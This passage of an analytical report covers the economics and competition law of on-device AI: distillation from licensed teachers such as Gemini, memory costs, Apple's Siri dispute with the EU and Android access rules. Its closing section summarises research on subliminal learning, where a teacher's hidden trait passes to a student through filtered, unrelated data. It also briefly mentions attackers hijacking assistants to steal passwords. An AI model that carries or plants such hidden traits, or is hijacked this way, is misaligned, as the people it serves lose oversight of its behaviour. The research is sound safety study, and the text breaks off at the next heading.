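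When the contract comes up for renewal, a supplier in this position can raise the price, restrict distillation or keep its best model for its own phones. Apple's agreement with Google runs for several years and is less than a year old, so nobody has yet seen how Google would behave at renewal. Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI company builds a successful new device around its models. Apple would then be competing with a company that had the better model and no reason to sell Apple access to it.

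Distillation reduces this dependence. If a supplier withdraws a rented server model, the features that need it stop working, but a student already on the phone keeps working and doesn't get worse when the teacher does, provided the contract lets the device maker keep it. The supplier can mainly affect the next version, so the device maker has perhaps a year or two to find another teacher. An open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier also limits how much a supplier can charge.

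The harder problem is that a company that stops training large models loses the people who know how, and may then be unable to resume training them when the contract ends. AppleInsider reports strained relations between Federighi and the models team, and says he worried about the pay that top AI engineers would demand. 9to5Mac reported that the team's goals were unclear in March. The State of AI Report had expected Apple's research on small models to put it ahead, but later concluded that it had underestimated how much an assistant needs a frontier-scale model behind it.

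A device maker that licenses a teacher can still train models of its own. Apple says it greatly expanded its own pre-training for the 2026 models and then used several stages of reinforcement learning, so its engineers are still practising much of what they would need to train a teacher. Apple hasn't shown that it can build a model as good as Gemini without Google's help. A device maker that licenses its teacher can protect itself by continuing to train medium-sized models and by testing, before each renewal, how much worse its students become with an open-weight teacher or one of its own.

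## What on-device AI costs and who pays

A training run or a licence for another company's model costs the device maker the same whether its customers make one request a day or a hundred. Each answer from a server adds a cost, which the device maker usually pays too, but the customer pays when the phone produces the answer.

### The fixed costs per device

Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, confirmed in November that the company has more than 2.5 billion active devices (AppleInsider, *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience*, 2026). The reported fee of $1 billion a year for Gemini is about $0.40 a year per device. Many of those devices are too old for the new features. If only a third can use the features, the fee is about $1.20 a year per supported device.

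The fee is uncertain because Bloomberg reported it while the two companies were still finalising the agreement, as 9to5Mac noted. But even a fee several times higher would be small for Apple, which had revenue of $479 billion in its 2026 financial year (Apple, 2026). According to a report quoted in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026), Apple spent $45.77 billion on research and development that year. This was $11.22 billion more than the year before, an increase of about 11 times the reported fee.

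Apple doesn't publish what a training programme of its own would cost, so the comparison rests on assumptions. If experiments and failed runs cost twice as much as the final run, a medium-sized teacher might cost $190 million a year: $30 million for the final run, $60 million for experiments and failed runs, and $100 million for 100 specialists. A frontier model might cost $500 million for the final run, $1 billion for experiments and failed runs, and $1 billion for 500 costlier specialists.

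| Annual cost | Total | Per device, 2.5 billion devices | Per device, 100 million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized teacher (assumed) | $0.19 billion | $0.08 | $1.90 |
| Reported Gemini fee | $1 billion | $0.40 | $10 |
| Frontier model (assumed) | $2.5 billion | $1.00 | $25 |

On these figures, Apple pays less than half of what a frontier programme would cost, but about five times the cost of a medium-sized teacher. A medium-sized teacher may be enough for the phone model, so much of the fee is probably for the large server model behind Siri. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the agreement is a cloud-computing contract. If so, the fee may also cover some computing that Apple would otherwise buy separately.

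The last column shows why a smaller device maker would consider open weights first. Almost anyone can afford to train the student. A run like the one for Apple's 3-billion-parameter model costs about $1 million, or one cent per device for a company with 100 million devices.

### A break-even for one phone

Running a model on the phone saves the device maker money if

requests answered on the phone × server cost per request > cost of the extra memory.

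None of the inputs is public for a real phone, so the example below assumes that:

- the user makes 10 requests a day for four years, or 1,460 days;
- each request has a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply;
- a small server model costs $0.10 per million prompt tokens and $0.40 per million reply tokens;
- the phone handles 80% of the requests;
- the model requires 4 GB of extra memory, the difference between an 8 GB and a 12 GB phone, at $10 per GB.

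A server request then costs (1,000 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00018. The phone answers 11,680 requests over its life, which saves the device maker $2.10, while the extra memory costs $40.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Server cost avoided | Extra memory | Requests per day to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.10 | $40 | 190 |
| Phone handles only 50% | $1.31 | $40 | 304 |
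| 4,000-token prompts, 1,000-token replies | $9.34 | $40 | 43 |
| Memory costs $3 per GB | $2.10 | $12 | 57 |
| Model needs only 1 GB extra | $2.10 | $10 | 48 |
| Server prices ten times higher | $21.02 | $40 | 19 |
| Server prices ten times higher, 1 GB extra | $21.02 | $10 | 5 |

The share of requests the phone handles matters fairly little, because the saving would be only $2.63 even if the phone handled all of them. The share may well be below 80%. In *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B, a phone-sized model, succeeded on only about half of the questions, though these included graduate-level problems that few people put to a phone.

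The server price has a much larger effect, and the right price to use depends on which server model would otherwise answer. If the alternative is a large model at ten times the price, a phone model that fits in 1 GB of extra memory pays for itself at five requests a day. But a request that a 3-billion-parameter model can handle on a phone could also go to a 3-billion-parameter model on a server, in which case the low price applies. A company with its own data centres would pay even less, because the assumed price includes a supplier's profit.

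A phone that reads every notification, sorts every email and suggests replies could reach 190 requests a day without the user asking for anything. Long assistant tasks also cost a lot on a server, but they are the ones a phone handles worst. The warm iPhone described earlier would take over a minute to write 2,000 tokens.

The requests that still go to a server may cost more than running the others on the phone saves. If the remaining two requests a day go to a large model at ten times the price, they cost $5.26 over four years. A device maker that wants to control its AI spending can therefore save more by limiting use of its large server model than by moving easy requests onto the phone.

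If the phone needs no extra memory, the device maker saves money from the first request. This is the case for Apple's smaller model, which runs on phones with 8 GB that many buyers already own. The user gives up some memory that other apps could have used and pays for electricity, which would cost about $0.13 over four years at 1 joule per token written and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

Even when a phone needs extra memory, the device maker may still keep its $2.10 saving by passing the $40 cost on to the customer in the phone's price. This works only while customers accept the higher price, and in 2026 they were already paying much more for their phones.

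### The memory shortage

The boom in AI data centres has made memory scarce. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a forecast by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for both working memory and flash storage. Server AI is therefore raising the cost of memory, the main component that on-device AI needs. Keeping a model in flash storage, as Apple does with its 20-billion-parameter model, helps only partly, because flash is scarce too.

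IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies an increase of about $227 from 2025. Part of the increase comes from a fall in the number of phones under $200, which IDC expects to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Having fewer cheap phones raises the average even if no other phone becomes more expensive. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30%.

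Total shipments would fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. In July, handset makers still thought the 2026 decline might stay in single digits (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*), but IDC now puts it at 14%. IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources think it could last until 2029 or 2030.

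In many phones, memory now costs more than the main processor. *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research had found this by the summer and expected shipments of entry-level phone processors to fall by more than 30% in 2026. Brands have responded by dropping cheaper models. These forecasts cover prices and the number of phones, so they don't show how often manufacturers have kept a model on sale but given it less memory. Either response slows the spread of on-device AI, because buyers who keep an old phone or choose one with 8 GB can't run the larger models.

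Companies differ in how much of the cost they pass on. Fan (2026), in *Samsung absorbs memory costs to chase smartphone crown*, reported that Samsung, which makes memory itself, planned to absorb part of the cost to keep sales steady and perhaps regain first place in shipments. Apple has both raised prices and accepted lower profits. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50% to 47.9% in one quarter, and about one percentage point of the 47.9% came from tariff refunds. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, reports that Apple expects a margin of 45 to 46% in the December quarter and attributes the decline to memory. Apple also increased its manufacturing purchase commitments by $33 billion in three months.

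High memory prices make compression much more valuable. Going from 4 bits to 2 bits per weight saves 0.75 GB in a 3-billion-parameter model, or $7.50 at the assumed price. IDC expects Apple to ship 247 million iPhones in 2027, so saving that much on each would total about $1.9 billion, almost twice the reported Gemini fee. But manufacturers buy memory in fixed sizes, such as 8, 12 and 16 GB, so a company saves this money only if the smaller model lets it choose a smaller size. Otherwise the user benefits, because other apps have more memory to use.

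### Do AI features sell phones?

Device makers hope to earn back these costs by selling more phones. Liang (2026) wrote in August, in *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*, that AI has become the industry's preferred explanation of where growth will come from. At first glance, Apple's results seem to support this hope. iPhone growth was around 20% for four quarters in a row, and iPhone revenue in the September quarter was 17.5% higher than a year earlier.

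But most of the growth came before anyone could buy a phone for the new Siri, which Apple introduced in June and was still rolling out in November (Apple, 2026). Apple's price rises also account for some of the revenue, and Snell points out that outsiders can't tell how much, because Apple doesn't publish the number of phones it sells.

Comparing Apple with its rivals isn't much better. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments by 15.8%, but Android includes nearly all the cheap phones that the memory shortage is removing from the market. A fairer test would compare two phones of similar price and design, only one of which has the AI features. Apple's range comes close to this, since only devices with 12 GB of memory get its larger on-device model, but those phones also have better cameras and screens.

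AI could increase sales enough to justify the spending even if the effect is too small to see in this data. If Apple earns $300 in gross profit on each extra iPhone, it would need to sell 3.3 million more a year, or 1.3% of the shipments IDC expects, to cover a $1 billion fee. Keeping a customer who would have switched to Android because Siri was worse counts as an extra sale. The case for spending on AI therefore depends heavily on how many iPhone sales it adds or keeps, which Apple may be able to estimate from its own customer data but outsiders can't.

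A feature that runs on a server could also work on old phones, so it gives people less reason to upgrade than one that needs a new phone. Device makers therefore have a reason to prefer on-device models even when a server would be cheaper, and perhaps to restrict some features to new phones even when older ones could run them.

### Subscriptions and app developers

A phone brings in most of its revenue on the day of the sale, while its server costs continue for years. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said in November that the company defers some of the revenue from each device to cover bundled cloud services, and that from the December quarter these will include the new Siri. If Apple assigned $20 of a $1,000 phone to these services, it would record $980 at the sale and $5 in each of the next four years. The buyer therefore prepays for AI on servers as well as on the phone, and buyers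 who rarely use Siri help pay for those who use it heavily.

Apple has begun to charge for heavy use of its cloud-based AI features by giving subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, a higher daily limit. The lower limit for everyone else caps what Apple spends on them, and the subscriptions bring in income from some of the most expensive requests. Charging this way also weakens the incentive to move work onto the phone, because a company that sells extra server requests earns nothing from them when the phone can do the work.

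App developers gain the most from on-device models. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets them use the model already on the phone, which works without an internet connection. At the server price in the example, a free app with a million daily users who each make 10 requests would cost its developer $1,800 a day, or about $657,000 a year. With the built-in model, the developer has no server bill.

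The device maker gets more useful apps at little extra cost. Because the model runs on the user's device, developers don't pay for each token, so they have less reason to keep prompts short and avoid pointless requests. An app can run the model in the background all day, and the user will notice only that the phone is warm and the battery is low. The operating system may therefore need to limit how much each app uses the model.

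### Does local AI save energy?

Sending a request to a server often saves the phone's battery. *EnerInfer* (2026) found that polishing a piece of text on a phone with the default settings took more than 138% of the power the phone used when a server did the work. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* cites an earlier comparison with the same result in most of the cases it covered.

The server uses energy too, but batching lets it share the work of fetching the model's weights among many users. Each time it fetches them, it can generate a token in each of many conversations.

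Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured both effects with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. When answering one question at a time, NVIDIA's B200 server chip gave 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max laptop chip. Processing 64 questions together raised the B200's power draw from 255 to 883 watts, but cut the energy per question from 6,449 joules to 548. Together, the better chip and the batching made the server about 28 times as efficient as the laptop. The researchers counted only the processors' energy, so including a data centre's cooling and networking would narrow the gap.

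Phones do better than laptops on energy use. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) ran six small models, each at three levels of quantization, on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 8 and a server with an older NVIDIA chip. Moving the same model from the phone to a server that batched requests reduced the energy per token by an average of 48% for the iPhone and 65% for the Pixel. Without batching, the server used more energy than either phone. A company that rents a whole server chip for a few users would therefore use less energy by running the model on their phones.

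The same experiments show that using fewer bits per weight doesn't always save energy. On both phones, 4-bit models used less energy per token than 6-bit models. They also used less on average than the 2-bit versions, because unpacking the 2-bit format takes extra work. The experiments used general-purpose software, so a company that designs its chip around a 2-bit model, as Apple can, may get a different result.

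Guégain and Coignion also estimate that a token generated on a phone causes five to seven times the carbon emissions of one from a batched server. This result depends heavily on their choice to spread the emissions from making the phone over 1,000 battery charges, as though wearing out the battery always meant replacing the phone. For the iPhone 14, manufacturing adds 3.8 grams of CO₂ for each watt-hour the AI model takes from the battery, while the electricity adds less than 0.6 grams.

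They tested battery lives from 500 to 2,000 charges and the server still had lower emissions, but they assumed throughout that battery wear leads to replacement. That link is weak for an ordinary user, because the phone in the break-even example would use about 13 full charges a year on AI and its owner would almost certainly replace it for some other reason. If only electricity is counted, including charger losses for the phones and data-centre overheads for the server, the phones in the study emit roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as the server. Based on Simon's energy measurements on a Mac, a well-designed combination of chip and model could close that gap.

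The best-known figure in favour of local AI comes from a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which compared two ways of answering 80.2 million questions in a day. The first sent every question to a 235-billion-parameter model on batched server chips. The second sent a question to one of four smaller models on a Mac whenever software predicted that the smaller model could answer it. When 80% of these predictions were correct, the second method used 64% less energy and cost 59% less. Perfect predictions would have cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%.

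But the researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than the Mac. The paper's measurements suggest that running those models on batched servers would save even more energy. The simulation supports distilling small models and sending them the easy questions, wherever they run. It also used models with up to 14 billion parameters per token, which are too big for a phone.

Local AI's one real economic advantage is that people already own the hardware. At the speeds measured earlier, the phone in the example would run its model for about 80 seconds a day, or 0.1% of the time. That would be a terrible use of a chip bought for AI, and Guégain and Coignion assume that a server is busy 80% of the time. But if someone bought the chip to take photos and play games, the extra 80 seconds cost almost nothing. On-device AI is cheap for society as long as it fits into phones that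 people would have bought anyway, but it becomes expensive when it adds 4 GB of scarce memory to each of them.

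## Who gains market power

Market power is a company's ability to charge more, or offer worse terms, without losing many customers. On-device AI can increase the market power of the few companies that can train the strongest models, the two companies that control nearly all phone operating systems outside China, and the small number of suppliers that make the chips and memory. A decision that weakens one of these groups may strengthen another, so it helps to consider each group separately.

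### Models, operating systems and chips

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Around 60% of European mobile users have a Google Android device, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and nearly all the others have an iPhone, which gives a score of about 5,200 (60² + 40²). Most phone brands in Europe use Google's Android, so they don't give an AI company separate ways to reach users, and counting them as separate competitors would make the market look far more competitive than it is.

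The supply of frontier models is less concentrated. Four suppliers of equal size would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and five would score 2,000. Concentration in chips is harder to summarise because a company can depend on different suppliers for training chips, phone chips and memory.

The table gives the likely direction of change for each route to a small model.

| Route | Frontier models | Access to users | Chips |
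|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own teacher | Concentration falls if the company keeps up with the leaders | Rises if the company also controls the operating system | Rises slightly, unless the company trains on its own chips |
| 2. Licensed teacher | Rises, because more products depend on one supplier | Little change | Rises if the supplier also provides the servers |
| 3. Open weights | Falls while developers keep releasing strong models | Little change | Falls slightly, because fewer companies need a large cluster |
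| 4. No teacher | Little change, since a small model doesn't compete at the frontier | Little change | Little change |

None of the routes does much to reduce Apple's and Google's control over access to users. An Android phone maker such as Samsung could weaken Google a little by promoting its own assistant, but that assistant would still need features that Google controls.

### Would device makers add competition at the frontier?

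Apple had three realistic suppliers for its new models: Google, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon). Kshirsagar (2026), in *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*, argues that no company was better placed than Apple to add a fourth, since it already has the devices and the customers. He questions whether a startup could do so if even Apple prefers to license. He adds that even if models become interchangeable, they may still come from only a few companies, which could raise prices in parallel.

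A licence may also reduce a company's incentive to compete later. In Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, compares Apple's Gemini agreement with Google to Google's payments to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. An American court found that those payments had made Apple less interested in building its own search engine. The AI agreement differs somewhat, because Apple pays Google for the model and still trains its own models. But the comparison is a good reason to watch whether Apple continues its own large-model project.

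A device maker that trains a teacher model only for its own products adds less competition than one that releases its model. If Apple replaced Gemini with an equally good model that it kept to itself, Google would lose a customer, but Samsung would have no new supplier. Xiaomi better fits what supporters of the first route hope for, because it released its large models for anyone to use. This made the market less concentrated for other companies as well as for Xiaomi.

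### How an operating system can favour one model

The opposing case is that a company that makes both the model and the operating system can keep better models out. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, which means that a platform owner gives its own product advantages it denies to rivals.

Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes what an assistant needs from the operating system. The user must be able to call it up, it needs information about what the user is doing, it must be able to act in other apps, and it needs memory and processing power. On Android, Google has reserved many of these for its own services:

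- Holding down the home button opens Google's tools, which can then see what is on the screen. "Hey Google" works even when the phone is idle because a low-power processor listens for it, and other companies' wake words couldn't use that processor.
- An Android feature called AppSearch lets the default assistant look through data that apps store on the phone. Only one assistant can be the default at a time.
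- Gemini can operate other apps in the background, for example to order food, through a feature closed to rivals.

A user can still install ChatGPT or Claude as an ordinary app, but an assistant is much less useful if it can't see the screen or send a message. Most people carry only one phone, so a rival can't reach them through another. Scott Morton adds that user interactions help a company improve its model, which could turn an early advantage in access into a lasting advantage in quality.

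A device maker's power to favour its own assistant comes mainly from controlling the operating system. Apple can favour Siri just as easily with a licensed teacher model as with its own. But owning the teacher changes the company's incentives. A company that licenses models wants its suppliers to compete, because that lowers the price at renewal, while a company that has spent heavily on its own teacher gains more from keeping users away from rivals.

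Integration also has benefits. Several apps can share one built-in model, which saves memory, and the system's owner can check what an assistant is allowed to do. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) warns that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or change files, and that a rival assistant with Siri's access could do so across every app. Scott Morton replies that users are asking for assistants with this access, and that Apple could set standards for the companies that get it. She also argues that Apple has already let Google offer AI services on iPhones. This point is weaker, because Apple runs the Gemini-based models on its own devices and under its own privacy rules. Google's involvement in training them doesn't mean that it can read an iPhone user's messages.

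### What Apple has opened to developers

In June 2026 Apple opened its Foundation Models framework to other companies' server models, such as Claude and Gemini. Any supplier can write a software package that follows Apple's standard interface, which includes how a model calls the app's own tools. App developers can therefore switch suppliers with less programming, which should make it harder for any one model company to keep them as customers.

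But the framework only lets developers choose the model inside their own apps. A travel app that uses Claude can plan a trip with the information the user has given the app. It doesn't gain Siri's ability to read messages, open files and act across other apps, the access at issue in Apple's dispute with European regulators. Users also can't use the framework to replace the model behind Siri. Singh notes that people could at least change a default search engine, whereas it is unclear whether iPhone owners will ever be able to change the model behind the phone's AI features.

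Apple also has a price advantage, because developers pay nothing per request for its on-device model. A rival's server model has to be noticeably better to justify its price. This isn't necessarily unfair, since the phone's owner has paid for the hardware, but it will lead many developers to choose Apple's model even if no rule requires it.

### Many products with one teacher

Licensing spreads the cost of a strong model over many products, but it also makes those products depend on one company. Fox Business' *Apple strikes major deal with Google to power Siri with Gemini AI* reports that Google's AI and cloud technology already powered much of Samsung's Galaxy AI before the Apple agreement. Once the new Siri reaches European iPhones, nearly every phone in Europe will have a built-in assistant that is Gemini or relies on models that learned from it.

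One consequence is that assistants trained from the same teacher can share its errors. Suppose two assistants each answer 5% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions (one in 400), and a user who compares their answers will usually notice a problem. If both have learned the same errors from one teacher, they could both be wrong on up to 5% (one in 20). The real figure would be somewhere in between, because each student also makes its own mistakes, and Apple adds training that Google's products don't have. Neither company has published a test that would show how often their models fail on the same questions.

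Apple's agreement to use Gemini also gives Google leverage over Apple. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) warns that Apple risks relying too heavily on a competitor. Elon Musk called the agreement an "unreasonable concentration of power for Google" (*Elon Musk Reacts to Apple and Google Teaming on Gemini-Powered Siri*, MacRumors, 2026). Musk has an obvious interest because his company xAI sells a competing model, but Google does have several kinds of influence at once. It supplies Apple's teacher model, its training chips and some of its servers, and it competes with the iPhone through Android and Pixel.

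Apple has leverage over Google too, because Google pays it far more for search traffic than Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. Scott Morton notes that this makes the Gemini fee hard to interpret. A 5% increase in Google's search payments would offset the whole fee. A smaller device maker has nothing comparable to bargain with, so licensing is riskier for it than Apple's example suggests.

### Does distillation spread capability?

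Distillation seems to reduce the concentration of market power, because copying a large model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. A university or a small phone maker can have a good small model soon after someone else has paid to train the large one.

But distillation passes on abilities that a larger model already has. When users expect a new ability, such as operating several apps in sequence, some company has to train a model to do it before others can distil it. Apple's recent history fits this pattern. In 2025 it could build a teacher cheaply from its own phone model, but a year later it turned to Gemini for its new generation. Apple also wanted a much better server model for Siri, so the change doesn't prove that the phone model needed a frontier teacher, but it does show that Apple still needed a large model despite its skill at making small ones.

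Distillation also helps the companies that own the teacher models, since they have fuller access to those models than outsiders do. As copying becomes easier, closed developers have more reason to restrict it.

How widely capability spreads therefore depends a great deal on who keeps releasing open weights. If all the developers of strong open models stopped, companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but the gap to the best closed models would grow by roughly a year for every year without a new release. Device makers that choose the third route depend on several developers' willingness to give away expensive models, which is a weaker dependence than relying on one supplier.

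### American law and the Gemini agreement

In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Among other things, Google had paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches on Apple devices for default placement. The final remedies judgment came on 5 December 2025 and applies for six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

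Google argued for lighter rules on AI because the original case hadn't covered it. The judge mostly disagreed and included Gemini. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, as the Department of Justice summarised the ruling. It may still pay for placement, which the judge declined to ban (PBS reported this in *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*). Two further rules affect device makers directly:

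- Google may not make payments or good terms for one product depend on the use of another, or on sidelining a competitor. A phone maker can take Google Search without taking Gemini, and can choose differently for each device and each place where users start a query.
- Any agreement that makes Google the default search engine must end after one year, with no automatic renewal.

The ban on exclusivity probably doesn't cover the Apple agreement, because it applies to contracts for distributing the Gemini app, while Apple uses Gemini to train and run models under its own name. The rule against tying payments together is more relevant, since it should stop Google from paying extra for search on condition that Apple uses Gemini. Such a condition would be hard to prove if the only evidence were that the two payments rose and fell together. The judgment also doesn't cover Google's trained models,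 so it doesn't entitle anyone to use Gemini as a teacher model.

The remedies could still change, because the Justice Department and eight states cross-appealed on 3 February 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Antitrust Newsletter* (2026).

No competition authority appears to have opened an inquiry into the Apple–Google agreement. Scott Morton has called for one in Europe, arguing that the terms are secret and that rivals could lose access to both major phone systems. Three American senators asked for an investigation of AI deals in February, but their main concern was companies hiring away a startup's staff instead of buying it. Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* describes generative AI cases that the European Commission has opened against Google and Meta under ordinary competition law, but the Commission announced both in December 2025, before Apple and Google announced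 their agreement.

Singh explains that authorities may hesitate to intervene because American law requires proof of harm to competition, and the market for models currently looks competitive. By the time the harm is measurable, users may have settled on one or two assistants, which a court will find hard to reverse.

### Europe's rules for Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid that problem by setting rules in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use.

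On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI on Android. Google must open 11 features, including the home button, wake words, data stored by apps and control of other apps. Most changes are due by 1 August 2027, and phones must be able to listen for several companies' wake words at once by August 2028. The rules also apply to Android phones from other manufacturers.

Two of the features concern small models directly. Other companies' assistants must get the same performance from Gemini Nano, the model already on the phone, as Google's own services do. Other companies must also be able to install their own on-device models, with the same access to the hardware, and share them with other apps. A small developer could then supply one model for every app on a phone, which previously only the operating system's owner could do well.

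Memory will limit how much this achieves. A phone with 8 GB may not have room for a second model beside the built-in one, and the Commission doesn't require manufacturers to add hardware. The built-in model will therefore keep an advantage on cheaper devices, even if Google follows the rules exactly.

Google also keeps some control over who gets access. It may set safety and security conditions for the five features that a rival assistant needs most, including app control and access to stored data. The Commission says that independent bodies as well as Google will certify rival assistants. A legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), objects that Google approves those bodies, chooses who hears appeals and can temporarily suspend an assistant that it believes is harming users. The safety and security risks justify some screening, but the screening would be more convincing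 if Google had less say over its competitors.

A decision of this type carries no fine by itself, as the European Commission (2026) explained when it announced the measures, but Google can expect one if it fails to comply. A week later, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions in its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

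### Apple's dispute over Siri

Apple has so far kept the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU. It says regulators would make it give every rival assistant the same access as Siri as soon as Siri launched. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would reach the same features, and wanted 18 months to introduce it while Siri was already available, but the European Commission refused.

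Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account, saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the law allows Apple to launch Siri but not to give it a head start.

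Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that the Mac isn't covered because the Commission hasn't designated macOS as a gatekeeper platform. Europeans can therefore use the new Siri on a Mac. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the iPhone version won't arrive before 2027 and that Apple has used its absence to put pressure on Brussels. By November, however, Apple was describing the talks as constructive, according to mobiFlip (2026) in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, which guesses that Siri will launch in the spring.

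MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) points out that Google took the opposite approach, putting Gemini into Android first and dealing with regulators afterwards. The EU's decision gives Google more than a year to open most of the features to rivals, and Gemini stays on the phones in the meantime. Apple asked for a similar delay before launching and didn't get it. Whatever the legal reasons, this difference rewards a company for launching first, even though the law is meant to prevent head starts.

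These duties are the same whether a device maker uses its own model as the teacher or another company's. Scott Morton argues that Apple must give rivals the same access whether Siri runs on Gemini or on a model Apple trained alone. In Britain, by contrast, the regulator had called Apple and Google an "effective duopoly", but the commitments they made in February 2026 concern their app stores, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Apple agree to app store changes* (2026).

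### China

The Chinese market is largely separate. Companies there must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, so foreign phone makers need a local partner. Samsung used Baidu's AI for some Galaxy AI features in China in 2024, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones there. Apple's agreement with Google therefore doesn't determine which models Apple can use in China, one of its largest markets.

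These restrictions keep Google from gaining the position it has elsewhere and have left room for domestic suppliers. A Chinese phone maker can train its own large model, as Xiaomi and Huawei do, or start from an open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The model market looks less concentrated than the American one, though users have no foreign alternatives and the government decides which services may operate.

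Chips are the tighter bottleneck. American export controls limit which NVIDIA processors Chinese companies can buy, so many of them turn to Huawei, which also makes phones, an operating system and large models. Huawei could favour its own Pangu models when it allocates scarce Ascend chips. So far, other companies' work has instead left Pangu short of chips, but Xiaomi and other phone makers would still take a risk by relying on a direct competitor for the chips to train their next teacher model.

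## What safety behaviour survives distillation and compression

Safety tests of a large model don't show how a distilled and compressed version will behave. The smaller model may have lost some of the large model's safeguards, and it may have picked up faults that nobody can see in its training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes how Cloud's team gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or extra training. The teacher then generated unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that hinted at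 the trait. They trained one student on this material and a control student on numbers from an unmodified model, then asked both students neutral questions about their favourite animal.

A student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. This happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model. The preference did not transfer when their base models differed, for example when a Qwen model learned from numbers written by GPT-4.1, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*.

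Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models and 10,000 filtered examples per trait. In an extreme case, Donald Trump's name appeared in about 78% of a Qwen student's answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Other results were much weaker. Some students chose an animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so reading the data would not have revealed the problem.

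*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to predict those numbers by acquiring the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the effect. Other models represent concepts differently, so the same numbers don't push them towards cats.

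The effect may depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained small adapters (LoRA is the standard method for this) but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Qwen student trained under the label "ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested under that label, but in 0.9% under its usual label. Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed only through adapters. Distillation during pre-training, as in Apple's 2024 and 2025 models, changes all the weights, so these experiments are weak evidence of a danger there. They are more relevant to an adapter that a device maker trains on a teacher's answers for a single feature.

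### From favourite animals to unsafe behaviour

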